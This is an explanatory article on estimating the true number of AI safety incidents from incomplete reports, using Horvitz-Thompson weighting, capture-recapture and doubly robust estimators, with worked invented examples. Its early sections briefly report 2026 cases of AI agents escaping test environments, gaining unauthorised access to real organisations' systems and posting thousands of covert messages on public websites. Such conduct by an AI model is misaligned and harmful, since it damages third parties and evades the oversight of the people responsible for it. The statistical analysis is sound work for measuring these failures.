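# Estimating the number of unreported AI safety incidents with the Horvitz-Thompson estimator

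## What is being counted, and how the Horvitz-Thompson estimator works

The Horvitz-Thompson estimator is a formula from survey statistics for estimating the size of a population from a sample. Each unit in the sample counts as one divided by its probability of being sampled, so a unit with a one-in-ten chance represents ten units, itself and nine others outside the sample. *Inverse Probability Weighting* (Datta and Polson, 2026) describes uses of the same weighting in survey sampling, causal inference and Bayesian computation. The question is whether it can also be used to estimate the total number of AI safety incidents from the ones that AI developers report.

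Counting the reports is not enough. *Scoop*, an article on the news site Axios (Mills, 2026), cited unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes, many of them not yet public. That figure includes tests in which the companies were trying to provoke misbehaviour, and it combines failed attempts with successful ones. The sources also knew of no real-world harm from most of the episodes. Still, the figure suggests that the number of public reports can be far below the actual number of incidents.

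A count of reports depends on two unknowns, the number of incidents and the probability that each is reported. A developer with 100 incidents that reports each with probability 0.1 will publish about ten reports, and so will a developer with 20 incidents that reports each with probability 0.5. The count can also change because reporting changes. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* together with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. A monthly count of reports will show a jump in September that reflects the new disclosure policy.

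### Incidents, near misses and reports

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025 and adopted a working definition based on effects. Under their definition, an incident is an event that caused real-world harm (a harm event) or could have but did not (a near miss). They distinguish incidents from issues, which are conditions of a system that make an incident possible. For example, an unintended internet connection on a test machine is an issue, and if a model uses it to break into a stranger's server, the break-in is an incident.

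The total could depend heavily on whether near misses are counted. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents resulted in no harm and fewer than 1% in major harm, and another estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harm events. Nobody knows whether the proportions are similar for AI. If they are, a total that includes near misses could be hundreds of times larger than one that excludes them, and two analysts who agree on the facts could differ by that factor. The phrase "could have caused harm" is also open to interpretation. If a model tries to leave a sealed test environment and fails, whether it came close to a serious breach depends on how secure one thinks the seal was.

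A report is an entry or document about an incident, and one incident can generate several. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that takes submissions from volunteers, files reports of the same event under one incident number, so it has more reports than incidents. The estimator counts only distinct incidents, so an incident with five news stories enters the sum once.

Wei and Heim also set out seven dimensions along which reporting systems differ. Two of these, the type of incident (safety, rights or security) and the level of risk that has to materialise before anyone reports, determine which incidents count toward the total. Four others affect how likely an incident is to be reported: who submits and receives reports, whether the law requires them, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what the recipient does afterwards. The last dimension, the policy goal, affects all the others,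 because a system designed to punish will deter some of the reports that a system designed for learning would collect. A change in a reporting system's design can therefore change the true total, the chance that an incident is reported, or both, and an analyst comparing two systems has to know which of these differ between them.

### One episode or many runs

The definition doesn't specify where one event ends and the next begins. Three disclosures from the summer of 2026 show how much the count depends on this boundary.

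Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and counted three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The three incidents came from six runs, because four of the runs hit the same organisation. In one incident, a model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. The total could reasonably be three, six or a larger number, depending on whether we count incidents, runs or affected systems.

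The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. In its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI catalogued 19 such actions but declared a single incident, because most of them arose from one sustained line of activity by one agent. Its investigation found no resulting real-world harm, so on Wei and Heim's definition this is a near miss, though a serious one.

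Anthropic has three episodes with six affected runs, while AISI has one episode with ten, so the choice of unit changes which organisation has more incidents as well as the totals. The choice matters even more for OpenAI. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes roughly 17,000 posts by the company's agents on a dormant German software wiki, which OpenAI calls "the wiki incident", in the singular.

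No unit is inherently correct, but some suit the estimator better. The reporting probability must apply to the same unit as the count, and it changes with the unit. Suppose a reviewer notices any given affected run with probability 0.1. An episode of one run then has a 0.1 chance of being noticed, while an episode of 20 runs has a chance of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88, if the reviewer's chances of noticing each run are independent. An analyst who gives every episode the same probability will therefore overstate the number of large episodes and understate the number of small ones. Counting by run doesn't remove this problem, because a developer that finds one bad run will normally search for the others in the same episode, and then all of them enter the record together. For that reason, the episode is usually the more convenient unit. Whichever unit the analyst picks, the rule for counting it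 must be explicit and the same for every developer.

### What the reporting probability consists of

An incident reaches the record through its developer only if the developer detects the event, recognises it as an incident and then discloses it. The reporting probability of incident i is therefore a product:

pᵢ = P(detected) × P(recognised, given detection) × P(disclosed, given recognition)

Incidents can go undetected for months. The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents dates to April 2026, but the company didn't find them until July. It found them in a review that it began after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. At AISI, general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network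 that disguises the origin of internet traffic. The institute had no monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran.

A developer can see everything that happened in an incident and still fail to recognise it as one, by classifying it as something else. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI handled the Hugging Face breach with a conventional security response but filed the wiki episode under misalignment, as another example of a kind of behaviour it had already published. Even for the breach, OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals could, with hindsight, have triggered an earlier response. Companies can also use classification to avoid reporting. Wei and Heim recount how US states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their breach-notification rules, and how companies then left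 breaches unreported even when thieves had taken the encryption key along with the data.

Most people who speak of unreported incidents have the disclosure step in mind. The Next Web relays a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki episode for weeks and kept it hidden while dealing with the Hugging Face fallout. Wei and Heim find that individuals and companies commonly name legal uncertainty and fear of liability among their top reasons for not reporting. They also cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law protected the reports from legal discovery.

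The factors are worth separating because different remedies affect different factors. On 9 September 2026 Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI demanding a list of all incidents in which its agents had escaped containment and engaged in unauthorised activities. Such a demand can increase disclosure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer detects half of its incidents, recognises 60% of those and discloses 40% of what it recognises. The reporting probability is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12. If the letter secures complete disclosure, the probability rises to 0.3, and the list still omits the 70% of incidents that the developer did not detect or recognise. The office also asked how OpenAI failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents had posted on public websites, which is a question about detection.

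The product covers only incidents that developers report themselves. Outsiders also add to public records. For example, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, not OpenAI, first described the wiki episode publicly. If a record accepts outside findings, the reporting probability has to include them. If outsiders would find and publish an incident with probability q, independently of the developer, the chance that it enters the record by at least one route is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)(1 − q).

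### The estimator and its variance

In 1952 Horvitz and Thompson presented a general technique for samples drawn without replacement from a finite population when some units have a better chance of selection than others. The paper, *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, gave the estimator its name, although some statisticians add a third name, Narain, for work published the year before. In its usual form it estimates the total of some measured quantity, such as income or weight, by dividing each measured value by that unit's selection probability and adding up. To count incidents, set the value of every incident to one. The estimate of the total N is then

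N̂ = Σ 1/pᵢ, summed over the reported incidents.

Strief and Meeden's *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson* gives the usual interpretation of the weight 1/pᵢ as the number of population units that the sampled unit represents.

The estimator is unbiased, which means that its average over many hypothetical repetitions of the reporting process equals the true total. The proof takes two lines. Let Rᵢ equal 1 if incident i enters the record and 0 if it does not, so that the sum can run over all N incidents, seen and unseen:

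N̂ = Σ Rᵢ/pᵢ, for i = 1 to N

E(N̂) = Σ E(Rᵢ)/pᵢ = Σ pᵢ/pᵢ = N

The second line uses only the fact that the expected value of Rᵢ is pᵢ, so incidents can differ from one another, developers can behave differently, and reports can depend on one another. Every pᵢ must still be known, and it must be above zero (a condition called positivity). An incident with no chance of being reported never appears in the sum, and no other incident is counted in its place, so the estimate is too low on average by exactly the number of such incidents.

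Positivity can fail through a definition alone. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover events such as the wiki episode. In a record that held only legally required reports, those events would have a reporting probability of zero, and no weighting of the other entries would bring them back. (Developers that never report anything raise the same problem on a larger scale, and a later section takes them up.)

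How far a single estimate is likely to stray from N depends on the variance. If each incident enters the record independently of the others, the variance of the sum is the sum of the variances. Each Rᵢ has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and dividing Rᵢ by pᵢ divides its variance by pᵢ², which gives

Var(N̂) = Σ (1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ, summed over all N incidents.

This is again a total over incidents that nobody has fully seen, and the same device estimates it. Weight each reported incident's term by 1/pᵢ:

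estimated variance = Σ (1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ², summed over the reported incidents.

An incident with an inclusion probability of 0.8 adds 0.25 to the true variance, one with a probability of 0.1 adds 9, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 99.

Independence is a strong assumption for AI incidents. The textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* derives the general variance formula, which adds a term for every pair of incidents that depends on how much more often the two appear together than they would if reports were independent. Developers tend to publish in batches, as OpenAI did with its six reports, and one company's disclosure can prompt a search at another, as happened at Anthropic. Both patterns make the pair terms positive. In an extreme case, a developer with 20 incidents makes a single decision to publish all of them, with probability 0.1, or none. Each incident still has a reporting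 probability of 0.1, so the estimator is still unbiased. But the estimate for this developer is 200 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 3,600, compared with 180 if the reports were independent.

### A worked example

In an invented example, developer A reports each of its incidents with probability 0.8, developer B with probability 0.5 and developer C with probability 0.1, and an analyst knows these probabilities. In one year, A reports 8 incidents, B reports 5 and C reports 2.

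| Developer | Reported incidents | Reporting probability | Estimated incidents | Contribution to estimated variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.8 | 10 | 2.5 |
| B | 5 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 2 | 0.1 | 20 | 180 |
| Total | 15 | | 40 | 192.5 |

By raw count, A looks like the worst of the three developers and C the best. After weighting, C has twice as many incidents as either of the others. This correction matters for policy because ranking developers by raw counts would punish the one that reports most faithfully.

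The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 13.9, the square root of its variance of 192.5. C contributes 94% of that variance with only two of the fifteen reports. One more or one fewer report from C moves the estimate by 10, compared with 1.25 for A, so the result depends largely on how many incidents C happened to report that year.

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 13 to about 67. The record already holds 15 distinct incidents, so a total of 13 or 14 is impossible. The interval includes these values because it assumes a symmetric normal distribution and is calculated only from the estimate and the standard error, without setting 15 as a minimum. The true distribution of the estimate is skewed and discrete. If C really has 20 incidents, it will report none of them about 12% of the time, one about 27%, two about 29%,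 and five or more about 4%, and each reported incident adds ten to the estimated total.

Cutting the interval off at 15 would fix only the visible part of the problem. The interval is symmetric, so it puts half of the uncertainty below the estimate, although most of the uncertainty lies above it. For C alone, we can calculate a 95% interval directly from the binomial distribution, without assuming a bell curve. Two reports at a probability of 0.1 are then compatible with anything from 3 to 69 incidents.

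A worse failure occurs in years when C reports nothing. If A and B still report 8 and 5 incidents, the estimate drops to 20. The estimated variance also loses C's contribution, because it too is a sum over reported incidents. The standard error falls to about 3.5, and the interval runs from 13 to 27, far below the true total of 40. The estimate therefore looks most precise in the years when the developer least likely to report incidents has reported none.

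### Basu's elephants

The statistician Debabrata Basu made a similar point with a story. In Basu (1971), *The Circus Example*, a circus owner has to ship 50 elephants and wants a rough estimate of their total weight, but is willing to weigh only one. Old records show that Sambo, a middle-sized elephant, was about average, so the owner proposes to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50. The circus statistician objects that a hand-picked sample cannot give an unbiased estimate. They compromise on a random draw in which Sambo has a 99/100 chance of selection and the other 49 elephants share the remaining 1/100 equally, so each has a 1/4900 chance.

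The draw selects Sambo. The owner wants to multiply Sambo's weight by 50, but the statistician insists on the Horvitz-Thompson estimate, which is Sambo's weight times 100/99. This puts the estimated weight of the whole herd at slightly more than Sambo's alone. The statistician loses the job after telling the owner that, if the draw had picked Jumbo, the big elephant, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

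The statistician's algebra is correct. If, for illustration, every elephant weighs four tonnes, the herd weighs 200 tonnes. The estimate is then 4.04 tonnes with probability 0.99 and 19,600 tonnes with probability 0.01, which averages to 200 tonnes, as the proof requires. Unbiasedness is a property of that average and doesn't guarantee that the one estimate the owner gets will be close to the true weight. Under this plan, both possible estimates are far from it.

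Basu's plan fails because its selection probabilities differ by a factor of almost 5,000 among elephants of similar weight. *Unequal probability sampling* shows that, for samples of a fixed size, the variance of the estimator is zero when selection probabilities are proportional to the quantity being measured. Elephants of similar weight should therefore have similar probabilities. If each elephant had a 1/50 chance of being drawn, the statistician would have reached the owner's own answer, 50 times the weight of the elephant drawn.

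The same applies to a count of incidents. Each incident has the value one, so the reporting probabilities would ideally all be equal, and any departure from equality makes the estimate less precise. In the example of A, B and C, the 40 incidents yield 15 reports on average. If every incident had a 0.375 probability of being reported, the average would still be 15, but the standard error would be about 8.2 instead of 13.9. An incident at C is like Jumbo because it is rarely reported but counts as ten incidents when it is.

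Statisticians' ways around Basu's result help less with estimating a count than with estimating a total weight. The best known is the Hájek estimator, which divides the weighted sum of the measurements by the sum of the sampling weights to give an average. Datta and Polson treat Basu's example as a "weak paradox" and use it to compare the Hájek and Horvitz-Thompson estimators. For the circus, the Hájek average is the weight of the one elephant on the scale, and multiplying it by 50 gives a sensible estimate for the herd. This works because the owner already knows the number of elephants. The number of AI incidents is unknown, and the sum of the sampling weights in the Hájek denominator is N̂, the estimate of that number. The Hájek estimator could help estimate the share of incidents that caused harm, for example, but it doesn't change the estimate of the total number.

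Another remedy limits the influence of the smallest probabilities. *Improved Horvitz-Thompson estimator in survey sampling* proposes a threshold that introduces some bias but reduces the mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth. In the invented example, suppose that A, B and C truly have 10, 10 and 20 incidents and that the analyst treats C's probability as 0.2 instead of 0.1. The typical error (the root of the mean squared error) falls only modestly, from 13.9 to about 12.5. But the estimate now averages 30 when the truth is 40, and the missing ten all belong to the developer that reports least. This trade-off may be acceptable in a survey of household spending, but it is doubtful when the purpose is to find out how much the developers that report least leave out.

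### Who sets the probabilities

In the circus example, as in any designed survey, the statistician chose the probabilities. He chose badly, but Sambo's chance of selection was known to be 99/100 because the selection was made with a table of random numbers. Datta and Polson note that inclusion probabilities may be known, if they come from the sampling design, or unknown, if they come from non-response, meaning people declining to answer. For AI incident reports, they come entirely from non-response, because no one draws incidents at random for publication. An incident's chance of being reported depends on how closely the developer monitors its systems, what it chooses to call an incident, and what it stands to lose by reporting.

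The analyst therefore has to estimate the probabilities before using them, which introduces errors that the next section covers. Such estimates are possible in principle. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft which estimated that 91% of them reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. At that rate, each reported collision counts for about 1.1, and a moderate error in the rate would barely change the total. But C's reporting probability is only 0.1, and an analyst who mistook it for 0.05 would double the estimate for C from 20 incidents to 40.

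Unlike a survey design, a developer's conduct also changes with time and circumstance. Anthropic's incidents from April were unlikely to appear in any record until the company began its review in July, and about a week later they were public. Their reporting probability therefore depends on when one closes the record. It may also depend on the incident. A severe event is harder to overlook and harder to conceal, but it is also more damaging to admit, and it is not obvious which effect is larger. If a developer reports its trivial incidents with probability 0.8 and its embarrassing ones with probability 0.1, a single rate for that developer will be wrong for both kinds, and it will have to be estimated from a record of mostly trivial incidents.

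## Theory: when the reporting probability must itself be estimated

The reporting probabilities cannot be estimated from the number of reports alone, because that number also depends on the unknown number of incidents. A developer that publishes 15 reports in a year may have had about 30 incidents and reported each with probability 0.5, or about 150 and reported each with probability 0.1. If incidents occur at random at a steady rate, the yearly number of reports would have the same average and the same variation in both cases, so more years of counts would not distinguish them.

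Treating the number of incidents as fixed makes little difference. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) examines this case, in which one observed count has to determine both the total number of incidents and the reporting probability. The likelihood, meaning the probability of the observed count under each pair of values, peaks where the total equals the number observed. It then declines along a ridge of pairs that all predict roughly the observed count. For 15 reports, the likelihood is 1 if there were 15 incidents and reporting was certain, 0.14 for 30 incidents at a reporting probability of 0.5, and 0.11 for 150 at 0.1. The peak arises because certain reporting leaves nothing to chance, so it is not evidence that reporting was complete. No unbiased or consistent estimator of the total exists when only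 this count is available.

### What repeat reports add

Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, proved a similar result for residents who report problems such as fallen trees to their city. In their model, incidents of a given type occur at a rate Λ, and residents report each open incident at a rate λ. If every incident stays open for a time T, the chance of at least one report is 1 − e^(−λT), and the city learns of distinct incidents at the rate

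Λ′ = Λ(1 − e^(−λT)).

The count of distinct incidents identifies only Λ′. A neighbourhood may have few reported incidents because its trees are healthy or because its residents rarely call.

Their solution uses duplicate reports, which an analyst would normally discard. Once the first report establishes that an incident exists, the number of further reports depends on λ but not on Λ. Liu and colleagues therefore start counting just after the first report and stop when the city inspects the problem or a set period ends. They estimate λ as the number of duplicate reports divided by the total time under observation.

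Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15 incidents are observed for an average of 60 days after their first reports, and that 9 repeat reports are filed in that time. Then λ is 9/(15 × 60), or 0.01 per day. If an incident stays open for 100 days, its chance of being reported at least once is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63, and the estimated total is 15/0.63, or about 24 incidents. Estimating the total therefore requires knowing how long incidents stay open, as well as λ.

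In New York, Liu and colleagues estimated that the average delay before a hazardous tree in poor condition was first reported was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For damage involving roots, sewers or sidewalks, the delays were about 111 and 221 days. Across census tracts, the estimated reporting rate tended to be slightly lower where there were more distinct incidents per tree, so a high count was not a sign of diligent reporting.

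The method requires that reports of the same incident be independent and that duplicates be logged. It suits potholes, which strangers come across separately, but not bed bugs in an apartment, because the people who might report them probably talk to each other. AI incidents include both types. Thousands of users can separately encounter a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, but when a model escapes a test environment, perhaps only the developer and one victim could report it. The AI Incident Database keeps duplicates, but news outlets often copy each other's stories. This would inflate λ, making reporting look more complete than it is and the estimated total too small.

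### What wrong weights do to the total

Any method of estimating the reporting probabilities will get some of them wrong. Suppose incident i has a true probability pᵢ but the analyst uses qᵢ. Each reported incident then counts as 1/qᵢ, and the proof of unbiasedness from the previous section becomes

E(N̂) = Σ E(Rᵢ)/qᵢ = Σ pᵢ/qᵢ, summed over all N incidents.

Each incident should contribute one to the expected total, but it contributes pᵢ/qᵢ, its true reporting probability divided by the assumed one. If the analyst assumes twice the true probability for every incident, the expected total is half the true number of incidents. Because only the ratio matters, an absolute error of a given size in qᵢ distorts an incident's contribution most when reporting is rare.

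Errors in the estimated reporting probabilities can also cancel in the total. Suppose the invented developers A, B and C have 10, 10 and 20 incidents and reporting probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. An analyst who applies 0.375 to all three gets the right total on average, because 15 expected reports divided by 0.375 is 40. But the estimates for the individual developers average 21.3, 13.3 and 5.3, so the most open developer appears to have four times as many incidents as the most secretive one, when it actually has half as many. If the analyst uses 0.5 for everyone, the estimated total averages only 30 and the ranking is equally wrong.

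Dividing the number of reported incidents by a single rate gives the right total only if that rate is the harmonic mean of their reporting probabilities, which is the inverse of the average weight 1/p. Suppose the developer that reports trivial incidents with probability 0.8 and embarrassing ones with probability 0.1 has 50 of each. It publishes about 40 trivial incidents and 5 embarrassing ones. The ordinary average of the probabilities among those 45 incidents is 0.72, which leads to an estimate of 62 incidents instead of 100. The harmonic mean is 0.45, which gives 45/0.45 = 100.

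Even an unbiased estimate of p biases the estimated total. Suppose p is 0.1 and the analyst's estimate is either 0.05 or 0.15, with equal chance. The estimate is right on average, but the weight is either 20 or 6.7, averaging 13.3 instead of 10. A developer with 20 incidents would appear to have 26.7 on average, if the error in p is independent of which incidents it reports. The bias arises because lowering p by a given amount increases 1/p more than raising p by the same amount decreases it. The bias shrinks quickly as the estimate improves. With an error of 0.01 in either direction, the average weight is 10.1.

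The problem gets worse when the estimate of p can be zero. If p is 0.1 and the analyst checks how many of 20 known incidents the developer reported, there is a 12% chance that the developer reported none. The estimated probability is then zero and the weight is infinite.

### Capture-recapture

Capture-recapture estimates p by checking one incomplete list against another. Ecologists mark the animals in one catch and count how many of them appear in the next. The same method can be applied to two lists of AI incidents, such as developers' disclosures and outside researchers' findings.

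Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers disclose 12 incidents and researchers independently find 20, and that 6 incidents are on both lists. The researchers' 20 incidents serve as a test sample for the developers' list, which contains 6 of them. The estimated probability that an incident gets onto the developers' list is therefore 6/20 = 0.3, and the Horvitz-Thompson formula gives 12/0.3 = 40 incidents in total. Starting from the other list gives the same answer, because 6/12 = 0.5 and 20/0.5 = 40. In general, for lists of n₁ and n₂ incidents with m in common,

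N̂ = n₁n₂/m.

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimator. The two lists together contain 26 distinct incidents, so the estimate implies that both missed 14.

In *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates*, Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell (2026) derive the formula from four assumptions: the population does not change between the lists, every member has the same nonzero chance of appearing on a given list, the lists are independent, and the record matching has no errors.

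The requirement of an unchanging population is hard to meet when incidents surface months later, as Anthropic's did. If one list closes in June and the other in September, the later list will contain incidents that the earlier one could not have included. Matching is also difficult because a developer and a journalist may describe the same event using different names, dates or units of counting. If the analyst misses one of the six matches, the estimate rises from 40 to 48. If the analyst instead adds one false match, it falls to about 34.

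The estimate is also less precise than it would be with a known probability. On these numbers, the chance that an incident appears on at least one list is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. If the analyst had known this figure, the estimate would still be 26/0.65 = 40, with a variance of about 21.5. Estimating it from the overlap adds about 71.8, more than three quarters of the total variance, and the standard error rises from 4.6 to 9.7. The figure of 71.8 comes from the simplest case of a formula in *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (Das, Kennedy and Jewell, 2021).

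Small overlaps also cause the inversion bias described above, because m is in the denominator. The usual remedy is Chapman's version, which *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) describes as a correction for small counts. It adds 1 to each list's size and to m, then subtracts 1 at the end, which gives 13 × 21/7 − 1 = 38 here. It also gives a finite estimate when the lists have no incidents in common, although the added 1s then strongly affect the result.

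### When one list affects the other

Suppose the same lists of 12 and 20 share 10 incidents instead of 6. The estimate is now 240/10 = 24, and the lists contain 22 distinct incidents, so only two seem to be missing. This estimate assumes that the lists are independent. The overlap may instead be large because researchers looked into events that developers had already disclosed, or because developers disclosed what researchers were about to publish. Either practice creates list dependence, meaning that being on one list changes an incident's chance of being on the other. The true total could then still be 40, with 18 incidents on neither list.

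Dependence can also push the estimate up. If researchers ignore incidents that developers have already disclosed, in order to publish something new, the overlap shrinks. With three shared incidents, the estimate would be 80.

The two lists cannot show which of these situations holds, because each can fit the observed counts exactly. In the original example, 6 incidents are on both lists, 6 are only on the developers' list and 14 are only on the researchers'. If the lists are independent, 14 incidents are on neither and the total is 40. If being on one list triples the odds of being on the other, 42 are on neither and the total is 68. If being on one list halves the odds, 7 are on neither and the total is 33.

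Independence is therefore an identifying assumption. The data cannot test it, and without it many different totals fit the data equally well. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues argue that any such assumption must be justified from the context, and that analysts should produce no estimate if they have no justified assumption. They criticise the common practice of fitting several models and comparing how well they match the observed lists, since models that match equally well can imply arbitrarily different totals. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (You, van der Laan and colleagues, 2021) similarly concludes that the assumption should be known to hold by design. A random audit, covered in a later section, can ensure independence because chance alone decides which incidents go on the second list.

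A third list makes it possible to relax independence, though not to do without an assumption. With three lists, each incident has one of eight patterns of presence and absence, and the analyst sees seven. The usual choice is to assume no highest-order interaction, which means that the association between any two lists is the same for incidents on the third list as for incidents not on it. The number missing from all three lists is then

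n₀ = (n₁ × n₂ × n₃ × n₁₂₃)/(n₁₂ × n₁₃ × n₂₃),

where n₁ counts the incidents on list 1 only, n₁₂ those on lists 1 and 2 but not 3, and so on. Developers and researchers may now influence each other, as long as they do so equally whether or not, say, a regulator also has the incident on file. That is weaker than independence, but it is hard to interpret and just as impossible to check. You and colleagues also point out that the formula needs at least one incident in every observable pattern. With a few dozen AI incidents, some patterns will probably be empty.

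### Probabilities that depend on measured features

Some dependence between lists has a visible cause. Das and colleagues give the example of two regions with equal populations. People in region A have a 90% chance of being on list 1 and a 10% chance of being on list 2, and in region B the chances are reversed. Within each region the lists are independent. Across both regions, half of all people are on list 1, but only 18% of the people on list 2 are also on list 1.

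With 100 people in each region, each list has 100 names and the two lists share 18, so the Lincoln-Petersen estimate is about 556, but the true total is 200. Calculating separately for each region gives 90 × 10/9 = 100, the correct number for each.

If both lists over-represent the same region, the estimate is too low instead. Each list again has 100 names, but they now share 82, so the estimate is 122. This second pattern seems more likely for AI incidents, because everyone who keeps a list notices a dramatic failure at a well-known developer.

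Suppose the analyst divides the invented incidents by severity. Of the severe ones, 8 are on the developers' list, 8 on the researchers' and 5 on both. Of the mild ones, the numbers are 4, 12 and 1. The totals are still 12, 20 and 6, but the estimate is now 64/5 = 12.8 for severe incidents and 48/1 = 48 for mild ones, or about 61 in all instead of 40. The larger figure is closer to the truth if severity accounts for the differences in reporting, but it depends heavily on the one mild incident on both lists. If the analyst had classed one of the shared severe incidents as mild, the total would be about 45.

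The Huggins-Alho method reduces this fragility by replacing separate groups with a curve. Kurtz (2013), in *Local Log-linear Models for Capture-Recapture*, credits Huggins (1989) and Alho (1990) with logistic regression models for two lists in which the probability of capture depends on measured features. For AI incidents, the model for one list might be

log(p/(1 − p)) = a + b × severity + c × size of developer.

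The analyst fits this model to the pattern of each known incident (first list only, second only or both), given that at least one list has it, because there is no information on unreported incidents to compare with the reported ones. For instance, if the two probabilities are 0.3 and 0.5, a known incident will be on both lists with probability 0.15/0.65, or 23%. The analyst chooses the coefficients that make the observed patterns most probable. Each known incident with features x then gets an estimated probability ψ(x) of appearing on at least one list, and the estimated total is the Horvitz-Thompson sum of 1/ψ(x) over the known incidents. This is called a plug-in estimate because it uses estimated probabilities in place of the true ones.

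The identifying assumption is that the lists are independent among incidents with the same features. The model also assumes that such incidents all have the same reporting probabilities and that the logistic curve has the right shape. Kurtz calls it a strong requirement that measured features explain all the variation in capture probabilities, and notes that papers often leave it unstated. For AI incidents, the analyst may know the date, the developer and the type of harm, but will rarely have a record of how embarrassing the incident was internally or whether a lawyer advised against disclosure.

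The variance formula also needs an extra term. *A Covariate Adjustment for Zero-Truncated Approaches* (Böhning and van der Heijden, 2009) splits the variance into two parts. The first is the usual Horvitz-Thompson variance with estimated probabilities inserted, and the second comes from uncertainty in the regression coefficients. The paper credits Huggins with first pointing out the need for the second part. Leaving it out makes the interval too narrow. The omission can be serious because an error in one coefficient shifts the weights of many incidents in the same direction, so it does not average out as chance differences between incidents do.

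Low reporting makes all of this harder. White (2002) concluded from simulations that the Huggins estimator performs reasonably well when at least 60% of the population has been captured. The invented developer C is far below that level, at 10%.

### Doubly robust estimators

Analysts can estimate the probabilities with flexible machine-learning methods, such as random forests, instead of guessing the shape of the curve. But the errors of these methods shrink slowly as data are added, and they generally carry over into a plug-in estimate. Das and colleagues' estimator adds a correction that removes most of this error.

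It uses three quantities, all of which the analyst can estimate from known incidents. Among known incidents with features x, let q₁(x) be the share on list 1, q₂(x) the share on list 2 and q₁₂(x) the share on both. If the lists are independent given x, the probability that an incident with those features appears on at least one of the two lists is

γ(x) = q₁₂(x)/(q₁(x) × q₂(x)).

In the example of 12, 20 and 6, this is (6/26)/((12/26) × (20/26)) = 0.65, as before. The plug-in estimate adds up 1/γ(x) over the known incidents. The doubly robust estimate multiplies each term by a correction factor:

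Y₁/q₁(x) + Y₂/q₂(x) − Y₁Y₂/q₁₂(x),

where Y₁ is 1 if the incident is on list 1 and 0 if not, and Y₂ does the same for list 2. If the estimated shares are right, the factor averages 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and changes nothing on average. If they are wrong, it moves away from 1 in a direction that offsets most of the error.

Suppose a regression in the same invented example estimates the share on list 1 as 13/26 instead of 12/26 and the share on both lists as 7/26 instead of 6/26. The plug-in estimate is then 13 × 20/7, or 37.1. The correction factor averages 12/13 + 1 − 6/7, or 1.066, which raises the estimate to 39.6 and reduces the error from 2.9 to 0.4.

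This happens because the remaining error depends on products of the errors in the parts, and the product of two small numbers is much smaller than either. As a result, the estimated total is accurate if the analyst estimates either q₁ or q₂ well, and also either q₁₂ or γ, even if the other two estimates are poor. This property is called "double robustness". The benefit is more limited with exactly two lists, because then q₁ + q₂ − q₁₂ = 1, so getting two of these shares right makes the third right too.

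Das and colleagues also derive the best precision that any estimator can achieve in large samples without further assumptions. That precision is lower when capture is unlikely, when few incidents are on both lists, and when capture probabilities differ widely across kinds of incident. AI incident records may well have all three problems. The method also requires some overlap between the lists for every combination of incident features, a demanding form of positivity. If no minor privacy failure appears on both the researchers' and the developers' lists, the data provide no way to estimate how many such failures both groups missed.

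Double robustness does not protect against a failure of the identifying assumption, which is that the two lists are independent given the features. The guarantees apply to the harmonic mean of γ(x) over known incidents, which equals the true capture probability only if that assumption holds. If it does not, the estimator converges to the wrong total.

The newest work in this line, by Dulce Rubio and colleagues, allows some features to be missing from the records. It uses three lists and assumes no highest-order interaction given the features. They applied the method to deaths in Gaza between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024 and estimated 59,441 (95% interval 50,708 to 68,173), about 26% above the official figure and about 10% below earlier estimates. The method requires features to be missing at random, which means that whether a feature is missing does not depend on its value, once the analyst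 accounts for everything that is always recorded. A developer that omits an incident's severity because the incident was severe would violate that assumption.

### Differences that nobody measured

The methods so far account for differences between incidents only when the analyst has measured them. Another approach is to assume that each incident has its own unmeasured reporting probability and to infer the spread of those probabilities from how often each incident turns up. *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003) showed that this fails in general, because reasonable models of the unmeasured differences can predict essentially identical data from populations of very different sizes. Even with very large samples, the analyst cannot tell which of these models is right.

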